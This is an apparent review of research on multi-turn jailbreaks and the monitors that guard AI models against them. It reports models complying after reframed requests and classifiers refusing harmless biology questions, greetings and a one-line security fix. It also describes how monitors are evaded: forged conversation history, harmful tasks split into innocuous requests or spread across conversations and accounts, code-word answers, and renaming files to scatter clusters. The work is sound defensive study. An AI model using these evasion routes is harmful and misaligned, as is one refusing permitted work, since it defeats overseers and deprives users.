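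For short conversations, the researchers generated two possible messages at every turn and followed every branch, which gave 2,048 paths in each run. For long conversations, they followed 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request. The guard model Llama Guard 4 labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
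| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The lowest figure, 15%, is for medical advice, whereas misuse classifiers mainly target requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The lowest figure for weapons was 36%. Most of the decline also came early. The share of Llama's replies about weapons that were safe fell by 39 percentage points over the first six replies and by 17 over the next 45.

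The conversations continued after the assistant's first unsafe reply, so a late reply could be unsafe because the assistant was elaborating on something it had already disclosed. Because the figures are the share of replies that were unsafe at each point, a conversation that failed at the second reply can also be counted as a failure at the fifty-first.

Llama Guard labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe as the conversations went on, usually about half or more by the later turns. The assistant's replies became less safe over the same period. Salmani and Lewis conclude that the assistant was reacting to the conversation history as well as to the latest message. They add that a message can look innocent but still serve the harmful goal, for example by asking for more detail about an earlier answer.

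The study used a misuse classifier, Llama Guard, to measure the assistant's behaviour. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that an increasingly hostile conversation may have influenced the classifier's labels, which could make a borderline reply look worse late in a conversation than early on. They also didn't compare these conversations with equally long ones that were harmless until the last request. Since the user asked for something harmful at the start, a system that blocked conversations at the first flagged message might have ended many of the hostile ones long before the fifty-first reply.

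*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, March 2026), a small study, found almost the opposite pattern. Owiredu-Ashley ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, one for each combination of five harmful goals and three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). The attacker was a Llama 3.1 70B model fine-tuned for the purpose. After each round, the same three models scored the reply from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance) without seeing the earlier rounds, so the history could not influence their scores.

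Four of the attacks succeeded. Three succeeded in the first round, when the attacker presented the request as academic research or a network test. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 first refused to write a phishing email, then complied in the second round when the attacker described the task as a security-awareness exercise. In the other 11 conversations, scores varied at first and then settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten. The models may have treated repeated attempts as evidence of bad intent, but the experiment can't show why the refusals became firmer.

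Eleven conversations without a late success are weak evidence that late successes are rare. If each had a 24% chance of a success after the second round, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The attacker was also poor at long conversations, because it had learned from attacks that used a single message. In trial runs of more than about 15 turns, the earlier text primed the attacker instead of the assistant, and the attacker gradually dropped its goal and began thanking the assistant for its insights.

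The studies also calculate their scores differently. Owiredu-Ashley's ADVERSA study stopped each conversation at the first success, so models that complied early could not raise the compliance scores of later rounds. Salmani and Lewis kept conversations in the average after the model had already failed. ADVERSA tested leading commercial systems, while Salmani and Lewis tested open models with 3 billion to 26 billion parameters. Neither result shows how an assistant responds to a harmful request that follows an hour of honest-looking work.

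### Forged history

The attackers described so far mostly had to send their text as a prompt or hold a real conversation. Another way is to alter the conversation history. A language model keeps no memory between messages, so the application stores the earlier turns and sends them back to the model each time. Anyone who can alter those stored turns can change what the model appears to have written.

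Some applications keep the conversation history on their own servers or with the model's provider, while others leave it in the user's browser. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins that add chatbots to websites. Eight of them, used by about 8,000 websites, accepted the history from the visitor's browser without checking whether it had been changed. A visitor could insert invented chatbot replies, or messages that appeared to come from the website's developer. Models give developers' instructions more weight than users' messages.

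Forging the conversation history made attempts to get unintended behaviour from the chatbots three to eight times as successful. The behaviour was often as mild as a customer-service chatbot writing code. The experiments measured how the chatbots responded, so they count as evidence on weakened refusals. After Kaya and colleagues reported the problem, the developers of the most widely used plugin fixed it, but many other plugins remained vulnerable.

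Many-shot jailbreaking can also depend on inserting invented turns. Anil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the basic attack required access to a model's API, the interface developers use to connect it to their own software, because ChatGPT and Claude's website didn't let users add false history. API customers routinely send the conversation themselves. They may edit it for good reasons, such as shortening old turns to save space, so a changed history isn't proof of an attack.

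A detector that lowers suspicion after harmless turns would be seriously vulnerable to forged history. Instead of chatting about a program for an hour, the impostor could submit the whole conversation in one request, including replies in which the assistant appears to have checked the program and accepted their account of it. A forger could also write the early assistant replies that, Hu and colleagues suggested, their detector used to confirm that a user's purpose was harmless.

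### What authentication can and cannot catch

An application can detect changes to the history by computing a digest, a short code derived from the text, every time it saves. It computes the digest again before the next turn. If even one character has changed, the two codes will almost certainly differ, and the application can restore the last unaltered copy.

Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, compared this method with four older defences that look for patterns typical of prompt injection, an attack that puts unauthorised instructions into the text a model reads. They inserted false claims into conversations and measured whether each defence detected them. In many of the tests, they also measured whether the model accepted the claim.

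| Defence | Altered histories detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Digest comparison | 126 of 126 on each of two models | 0 of 600 |
| Four pattern-based defences | 10% | 35% to 50% |

The digest method got a perfect score, but it compares stored text without using the model, so the 126 tests mainly confirm that the software works. Its false-alarm rate was zero because an unchanged history always produces the same digest.

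The false-alarm rates for the pattern-based defences are much less precise. Each comes from 20 harmless sessions, so the 35% figure means seven false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 57%. These defences look for attempts to override instructions, so the figures don't carry over to classifiers that look for requests about weapons or cyberattacks. The defences caught every attack that openly instructed the model to accept a false claim, but they were unsuited to detecting altered history because a forged reply can use ordinary language.

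Checking who supplied an instruction produced fewer false alarms than checking its wording. Two defences that checked the source flagged none of the harmless sessions and kept acceptance of the false claim at or below 1.2% when the attack used recognisable instructions. But they still relied partly on what an attack looked like. When the attack was reworded to remove the telltale markers, the model accepted the claim 47.7% and 49.5% of the time with the two defences, compared with 48.6% with no defence.

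Digest checks also appeared to slow conversations down. The median delay per turn was 11.6% on one model and 13.8% on another, although Giovanny and colleagues had aimed for less than 5%. On the slower model, the delay was about 3.3 seconds. The digest takes microseconds to compute, so most of the delay probably came from elsewhere.

In 20 further tests, the attacker changed the history and replaced the stored digest to match. The check detected none of these changes. An application can make this attack harder by signing the history with a secret key, as long as the key stays secret. In another 20 tests, the attacker put the false claim in the current message instead. The check detected none of these either, because the stored history had not changed.

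The same limit applies to users who lie from the start. If the impostor actually spends an hour chatting about an invented program, the application will store an accurate record of that conversation with a valid digest. Authentication can still establish that the turns took place, that the provider's own model wrote the replies, and that any classifier running at the time had a chance to check them. It can't establish that the program exists or that the user has permission to test it.

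Giovanny and colleagues built 120 sessions in which an attacker spreads a false claim over several pieces, each harmless by itself. They used two methods, and none of their checks raised a flag. The models never accepted the claim with one method. With the other, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accepted it between 19.5% and 34.1% of the time, and more often when there were more pieces. Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests creates a similar problem for misuse classifiers. Giovanny and colleagues recommend monitoring the whole conversation. However, they also cite earlier research in which a monitor separated attacks from ordinary use almost perfectly in tests, but then flagged nearly all harmless conversations that followed a course similar to the attacks.

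## Tests on harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Suppose a chatbot may reveal any one digit of a four-digit code but must never reveal the whole code. Someone can still get the code by asking for one digit at a time. Even a perfect filter would let all four answers through if it checked each one separately, because no single answer breaks the rule. *LLM Censorship* (2023) calls such requests "mosaic prompts" and argues that output filters can't stop them unless the company severely restricts what people may ask.

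Pramod and colleagues define the difference formally. For a harmful goal h:

direct harm: at least one message achieves h by itself

decomposition: no single request achieves h, but the requests together do

In a decomposition attack, the probability of h is close to 0 given only the latest message, but approaches 1 given the earlier messages as well. A detector that scores each message separately therefore gets almost no evidence from any of them. CUSUM and the other scoring rules can't fix this, because they only combine the scores they receive.

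Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much attackers gain by splitting up harmful questions. They wrote 50 hard biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and a small unrestricted model can't answer. The small model split each question into innocent-looking parts, sent these to a stronger model and combined the answers. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the questions when asked directly and 18.7% under the best jailbreak tested. With the questions split up, the attacker got 50.6% right. On models that refused less often, jailbreaks sometimes worked as well as splitting, or better.

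The parts were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 when distinguishing them from parts of similar biology questions that models normally answer, compared with 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of both kinds of attack raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

### Monitors that read the conversation so far

A cheap defence is to check the user's requests together. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), by Chen, Joshi and colleagues, proposes one such design, which Pramod and colleagues summarise and reimplement. After each request, a language model reads all the requests so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. The system stops the conversation once the probability passes a threshold. According to their summary, small models given worked examples or told to reason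 step by step did better than reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost. Inserting random harmless tasks made the attacks harder to recognise.

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark on the same attacks, which have 3 to 13 requests each, typically seven. The original data contained only the user's side, so the team had Gemma 4, an open Google model, write an AI agent's replies and simulate the results of its tools, such as email and web search. The table shows how well five monitors, all run on Gemma 4, detected the attacks when they could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

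| What the monitor judged | AUC | Attacks caught | First flag on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Purpose of the whole conversation so far | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Agent's latest action, with the conversation as context | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious quotes picked from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| Requests and tool results, using Chen, Joshi and colleagues' simplest prompt | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |

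Reading the conversation cut the share of missed attacks from about 22% to between 4% and 7%. The team ran the first two monitors on nine models, and the monitor that read the conversation had a higher AUC on all nine, by 0.033 to 0.089.

The monitor that read single messages still did much better than the definition of a decomposition attack would suggest, because many of the attacks were not cleanly split. A language model labelled the agent's first harmful action in 1,059 attacks, and in 636 of them that action came before the step that completed the goal. Gemma could see the attacker's goal while it wrote the agent's replies, and it sometimes acted on the goal early. Attacks whose steps were all harmless by themselves would probably widen the gap between the monitors.

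A flag counts as "on time" if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the goal. Almost all the other flags came too early. Of the 21 early flags the team examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message before sending it, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a plain mistake. Stopping an attacker during preparation is useful, but a monitor that reacts to preparation may also stop honest users whose work begins the same way.

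A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it has to judge. In the benchmark's second part, on prompt injection, the harmless conversations also contain a planted instruction, but the agent ignores it. There, the monitor that judged the purpose of the whole conversation had an AUC of only 0.52, while the one that judged the agent's latest action reached 0.985. When the team changed the attacks so that the agent declined the first harmful step, the whole-conversation monitor still gave the refusal an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10. More history gives a monitor more alarming text to react to, even if the assistant did nothing wrong.

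Most of the monitors could not work with a false-positive limit much below 10%. At a 2% limit, five of the six combinations of the three main monitors and two types of attack had no usable threshold, because too many harmless conversations received the highest possible score. The four prompts from Chen, Joshi and colleagues that included worked examples could not meet even the 10% limit on Gemma.

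Small models performed well. A 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had an AUC of at least 0.90 on the attacks without filler when it read the conversation. Step-by-step reasoning was a poor use of computing power. It made Gemma's output 49 to 80 times longer and raised its AUC by only 0.013 to 0.036. It made Qwen3.6's output 38 to 113 times longer and slightly lowered its AUC.

Rereading the whole conversation after every message also requires more computation. In a conversation of 50 messages of 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 10,000 tokens, while one that rereads everything each time processes 255,000.

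### Harmless requests as filler

Pramod and colleagues also tested whether harmless requests help an attacker hide. They inserted a request from a harmless task into each gap between the harmful task's requests with a probability of one half. An attack with seven requests therefore gained about three harmless ones. Gemma then wrote new replies for the whole conversation.

Every monitor run on Gemma caught fewer attacks with filler, but the drop was only 1 to 5 percentage points, and the AUC changed by at most 0.012. The following miss rates are derived from the detection rates the team reports for the attacks without filler and for both sets combined.

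| What the monitor judged | Missed without filler | Missed with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message alone | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Purpose of the whole conversation so far | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Agent's latest action, with the conversation as context | 4.7% | 6.6% |

Misses more than doubled for the monitor that judged the whole conversation, although from a very low level. The inserted filler requests may not be the cause, because the monitor in the first row was not shown them when it judged a harmful step, yet its miss rate rose by the most percentage points. Some of the change probably comes from the agent's new replies, in which it may have worded its harmful steps differently.

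The test may also understate the effect of filler, because the attacks with filler averaged 42 messages while the harmless conversations used for comparison averaged 28. One high score is enough to flag a conversation, so the monitors had more chances to flag the longer attacks. Adding the same amount of filler to the harmless conversations would have made the comparison fairer.

The losses are much smaller than in Chen, Wu and Hu's tests with long filler, but here most of the requests belonged to the attack. The filler was also sometimes related to the attack. In 94 of the 582 conversations, two neighbouring requests were nearly identical, often because the harmless task began with the same kind of research as the harmful one.

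Adding a few harmless errands therefore does little to hide an attack from a monitor that considers the whole conversation. But the test only measures whether the errands distract the monitor. They don't make the harmful requests look legitimate, as the impostor's hour of invented debugging is meant to do, and an innocent explanation of that kind could be more effective.

### Attacks spread over several conversations

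An attacker can also start a new conversation for each part of the task. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested this on nine models with two harmful tasks. They counted an attack as successful if it produced at least half of the parts the task required. The average success rate was 18.7% when they sent all the requests in one prompt, 26% when they sent them one by one in the same conversation, and 37.4% when they sent each in a new conversation. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

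To detect such attacks, a company has to combine evidence from several conversations, but it can't send a user's entire history to a classifier each time. The simplest option is to check only the most recent requests. Brown and colleagues (2025) found that this worked when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful. It failed when the attacker added many harmless requests, because the classifier no longer checked the earlier harmful ones.

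They then kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and had a classifier judge those together. With Llama 3 70B, this raised the AUC to 0.86, from 0.71 when requests were judged one at a time. With their specially trained version of Llama Guard 3, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Large amounts of filler still raised the false-positive rate significantly for every classifier they tried.

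Isak and Dressman's own detector, Magnet, uses a checklist. Experts list the components that each known type of attack requires, and a language model marks which ones the assistant has produced in each conversation. Magnet combines the marks from all of an account's conversations and flags the account once they cover enough components of any one attack. It ignores the user's stated reasons, since these are easy to invent. The comparison included a detector from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) that keeps the 20 most suspicious messages.

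| Detector | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

The test set had 336 cases. If half were attacks, as the figures suggest, Magnet caught only five more attacks than the detector that kept 20 messages. The three detectors would have raised 3, 7 and 6 false alarms among the 168 harmless cases, so combining conversations helped catch many more attacks but roughly doubled the false alarms.

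Adding harmless conversations barely changed any of the three detectors' results, despite the claim in the paper's introduction that it weakens the detector that keeps 20 messages. Repeating a suspicious conversation had a larger effect. When an attacker filled the history with 25 copies of one, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the 20-message detector and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. Results with fewer copies were erratic, and with 15 copies Magnet did worse than the 20-message detector.

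Harmless conversations never remove a mark from Magnet's checklist, so users can't hide anything by adding them. The same rule could hurt honest users. A web developer may build a login page in one month and a tool for sending email in another, and both could match items on a checklist for fraud. She is likely to match more items the longer she uses the account. Isak and Dressman drew their harmless cases from WildChat and from failed attacks, so they didn't test Magnet on years of professional work.

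### Linking activity across accounts

Attackers can avoid account-level detection by using several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack of this kind and a monitor to detect it. One model was given an exercise from a hacking competition. It divided the exercise into narrow tasks, described them as ordinary engineering work, and assigned them to agents that each received only their own part. The first model couldn't solve any of the hardest exercises alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them with help from stronger agents.

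A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, almost always caught attacks that were split up within a single conversation. It caught the distributed ones only about 20% of the time. The new monitor adds a way to find related conversations:

1. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An encoder turns the request and its conversation into a point that lies close to those of similar conversations.
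3. The system compares this point with the centres of existing clusters, which contain conversations from many accounts. It adds the conversation to the nearest cluster or, if none is close enough, starts a new one.
4. If the request is suspicious, or several others in the cluster are, a language model reads it alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

The system compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres instead of with every past conversation, and most requests never reach the last step. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests.

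The team mixed the attacks into ordinary records of coding agents and web assistants. It counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the attack's harmful requests, so an attack counted as caught could still have made progress through other accounts.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
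| 10 | With clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a less strict setting with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the cluster monitor caught 85.0% of attacks and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. History can therefore reduce false alarms even when a system uses it only to add suspicion, so that attackers can't lower suspicion by sending harmless messages. The extra evidence about real attacks lets the company judge single conversations less strictly and still catch as many attacks.

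However, the false-positive rates don't show how the monitor would treat security professionals. The harmless traffic was mostly ordinary software and web tasks, and the rules treated every hacking exercise as forbidden. The team chose this policy to make the test possible and doesn't argue that companies should refuse such exercises. In its instructions to the language model, the team warns that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

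Clusters also create a new kind of false alarm. If the developer's question about her bug resembles requests from several attackers, the system may review it because of their messages. The language model might then clear her, but it would evaluate her question alongside the most suspicious messages in the cluster.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter an attack over several clusters and delay the review. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the clusters too long and caused many false alarms. In response, the team searched several related clusters at once and removed duplicates from the stored evidence.

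In the exercise, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other conversations. This was also true of ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same text. With earlier text from the same conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

### False alarms at realistic attack rates

In the most realistic of these tests, about one conversation in 100 was harmful, compared with one in 10,000 in the earlier illustration. If a cluster monitor refused 1.47% of harmless conversations and only one conversation in 10,000 was harmful, more than 99% of its alarms would be false, even if it caught every attack.

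The cluster monitor would probably catch fewer attacks if there were 10,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one. It has to find related pieces of an attack across many conversations, which becomes harder as harmless traffic grows. For a detector that reads one conversation at a time, the false-positive and false-negative rates don't depend on how common attacks are. Brown and colleagues report that the cluster monitor performed much better with 10 harmless conversations per harmful one than with 100, and they did not test it at 10,000.

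The attacks are also artificial. Researchers or language models chose how to split the tasks, and in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, Gemma wrote every reply and was the model behind many of the monitors. Reading the whole conversation also helped monitors that used other companies' models, so the advantage doesn't depend on Gemma judging its own writing. But the conversations were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker who was refused could try a different split.

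None of these studies includes many honest users whose requests together look dangerous. The developer might ask how her program handles input, then why it crashes, then whether an attacker could exploit the crash. Someone planning to attack the same program could ask the same questions in the same order. A monitor that checks for harmful combinations might therefore be more likely to flag her based on the whole conversation than on any single message.

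## Classifiers that block in real time: evidence from deployed systems

In most of the experiments on harmful requests, researchers chose or wrote the conversations, so the results don't measure how often a classifier interrupts people in ordinary use. Anthropic has published refusal rates from its own traffic for several versions of its classifiers. Across these versions, the company switched from checking the model's replies in isolation to checking them together with the conversation.

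### Separate checks for inputs and outputs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. A language model writes example conversations based on these rules, and the classifiers learn from them. Rules about permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, are essential for limiting false alarms.

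The system had two classifiers. One read the whole input. The other read only the model's reply, updated its score after every token, and cut the reply off if the score rose too high.

About 183 active red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early prototype, and none found a single attack that drew detailed answers to all ten of the team's questions about weapons. But the prototype was impractical because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The team then wrote many more rules about permitted content, added training data and reset the thresholds. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

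The 0.38% refusal rate that people often quote for the first Constitutional Classifiers comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons. The same method, applied to wider rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

The team set the thresholds to allow at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations, but a refusal rate of up to 5% on single-turn ones. It was therefore much stricter about interrupting users already in a conversation.

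Cunningham and colleagues later found two ways around this design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless text, so that the input looked innocent until the model put the pieces together. They could also have the model answer in code words, such as the "food flavorings" described earlier, which a classifier can't decode from the reply alone. Sharma and colleagues had anticipated the second attack and trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code, but if it missed one, the output classifier was unlikely to catch the answer.

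Disguising a request also makes the model's answers worse. One such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. The difference between the two worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Checking the reply together with the conversation

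Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the input and then keeps scoring the reply as the model writes it, a few tokens at a time. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier worked well when they let it read the replies too, so they didn't need to train a new one.

The comparison covered four systems. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

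| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Production queries refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first two rows are the closest thing to a production test of whether context reduces false alarms. The team had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on real traffic the exchange classifier refused about half as many queries as the older design, or 35 fewer per 100,000. Nobody checked which refusals were correct. Still, if misuse was about equally common in both sets of traffic and the exchange classifier caught at least as much of it, the drop must have come from fewer false alarms.

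The two systems differed in more than context. The older design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, and people may have used these models for different things. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model hardly affects the red-teaming results, because earlier work showed that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. That argument doesn't extend to refusal rates, which depend on what users ask. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check replies than the older design did, which may explain some of the improvement. The older design also had two classifiers, either of which could raise a false alarm.

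Red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query in the exchange classifier as in the older design, but the counts are so small that this is weak evidence of greater robustness. If the two systems were equally robust, we would expect about four of the 15 vulnerabilities to be in the exchange classifier, and two or fewer would be there by chance about a quarter of the time. One of the exchange classifier's two vulnerabilities let red-teamers get answers to all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find. Four of the older design's 13 also did, and they took 27 hours to find on average.

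The last two rows are harder to compare with the others because the team changed the rules of the red-teaming programme. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions and the grading criteria, and paid more for attacks that worked on every question. No participant found an attack that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

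In its summary for general readers, Anthropic reports that the final system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original's. This compares 0.05% of queries with the 0.38% from 2025, although the earlier figure was an increase in refused conversations, measured on a classifier that covered fewer kinds of weapon. The drop from the older design's 0.073% is about a third. The final system also refuses somewhat more than the plain exchange classifier, and its main advantage is that it needs about a fortieth of the computing power.

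### How the final system reaches a verdict

The final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works in four steps:

1. An activation probe scores every exchange as the model writes its reply.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
3. The system combines the two scores, both expressed as log odds of harm: final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.
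4. If the final score is too high, the system refuses.

Out of 100,000 queries, the probe would pass about 5,500 to the second classifier, and the system would refuse about 50. More than 99% of the probe's alarms would therefore not lead to a refusal. The refusal rate comes from a "shadow deployment" in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic in the background.

Because the system takes a weighted average of the scores, neither part can decide a borderline case alone. Suppose the threshold for refusal is 0 and the probe gives the developer's question +2. If the second classifier gave it −2, the combined score would be +0.2 and the system would refuse. At −3, the combined score would be −0.25 and the question would pass. To overrule the probe, the second classifier's score has to be about 1.2 times as large in the opposite direction. In the Gemini cascade, however, the language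 model decides the uncertain cases by itself.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe caught almost as many attacks as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests. A probe that blocked requests by itself would therefore probably block more harmless scientific requests than one that only sends requests for a second check.

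OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but its first stage is a fast classifier that determines whether the content is related to biology, according to the description that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Under that design, a biologist's questions would routinely go to the second stage. Anthropic's probe instead checks for signs of an attack, so it can let an ordinary biology question through at the first stage.

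Both parts of Anthropic's system can use earlier turns. However, the team compared probes and classifiers only on exchanges of up to 20,000 tokens, so the results don't show how either performs on the very long inputs where other studies found dilution most harmful.

### How training treats a harmless opening

The probe gives a score after every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. This causes a problem when a conversation starts innocently and turns harmful. Suppose two conversations share the same harmless opening, then one moves on to weapons and the other stays harmless. If every token inherits its conversation's label, the same opening counts as harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The probe then minimizes its training loss by giving the opening a 50% probability of harm, although nothing in it is harmful.

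A classifier with that habit would be suspicious of ordinary openings because of what sometimes follows them. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving the tokens different weights in the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

wₜ = exp(zₜ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zₜ is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and Lₜ is the penalty for disagreeing with the label at token t. A token's weight increases with its score and is almost zero when the score is low.

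In a harmful exchange, ten harmless opening tokens might score −3 and ten harmful tokens +3. With equal weights, the opening would account for half of the total, and training on the "harmful" label would push its scores up. With these weights, the opening accounts for about 0.25%, so the probe can keep scoring it as harmless with almost no penalty.

In a harmless exchange, the same formula penalizes false alarms heavily. If 19 tokens score −3 and one wrongly scores +3, that one token gets about 95% of the weight, and training pushes its score down hard. This weighting suits a system that blocks in real time, because a single high score is enough to stop the reply.

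In deployment, the probe uses a moving average that gives recent tokens the most weight, so an attacker's hour of harmless conversation should have almost no direct effect on the score of a new request. The earlier conversation can still affect the score indirectly, because the model's internal states depend on earlier text. The probe could therefore learn to score a question about a bug differently after an hour of debugging, but an attacker could mislead it by faking the debugging.

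The team measured the effect on attacks but not on harmless openings. They set every version of the probe to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The version with both weighting and averaging let through the fewest attacks, about 1.4%, and the version with neither let through the most.

### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Few users would notice a refusal rate of 0.05%. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 cover many more subjects, and Anthropic said at the launch in June 2026 that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries, but the Fable 5 safeguards clearly affect far more people.

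Complaints began within a day. In *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, published on the technology site The Register, Claburn (2026) quotes Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that the classifier diverted the first turn of essentially every session to an older model. This included a session whose only message was "hello!" and in which no files had been loaded. Other users reported trouble with the word "cancer" and with editing a security architect's résumé. The article gives no cause for the "hello!" alarms. Since the classifiers check everything the model reads, they may have reacted to text that Famulare had not typed, but this is a guess.

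An outside user who publishes as seconds0 ran a small test with 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 (36%), while the older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 of the 15 on virology, and none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The 36% depends on the mix of subjects, so it doesn't estimate the block rate for ordinary traffic. But the results by subject fit Anthropic's decision to block nearly all biology at launch.

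Conversation history couldn't have prevented these false alarms, because the exam questions stood alone and Famulare's session had only just begun.

A complaint from November is closer to the developer's case. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in their own product. It found an oversight that needed only a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped the work before it was finished. The engineer objected to the identity check and the wait when applying for an exemption, and completed the repair with an open model.

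If this account is accurate, the classifier blocked a repair even though the conversation showed that Claude had found the fault and the engineer wanted to fix it. The transcript couldn't prove that the engineer owned the product, so a classifier could have interpreted the history correctly and still lacked the information to decide whether to allow the work. But an attacker would seem to gain little from a one-line repair to a product they don't control.

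After a false alarm, an older model answers instead, so the user usually gets a somewhat worse response. Results from *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of AI agents, give a rough idea of the difference. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of the tasks were diverted. The diverted tasks may have been harder, which would explain some of the gap.

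Complaints resumed after Anthropic restored access to the model in July. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reports that users on Reddit and elsewhere blamed the filters for blocking many software development tasks. Anthropic had warned of this when it announced the relaunch. Posts like these show which kinds of work the classifiers interrupt, but not how often, since people rarely post about requests that go through.

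### Why visible refusals can mean more false alarms

Another dispute at the launch concerned safeguards hidden from users, which made Fable 5's answers less effective when a request might help someone build a competing AI model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Claburn. After protests, the company apologised and made these safeguards visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

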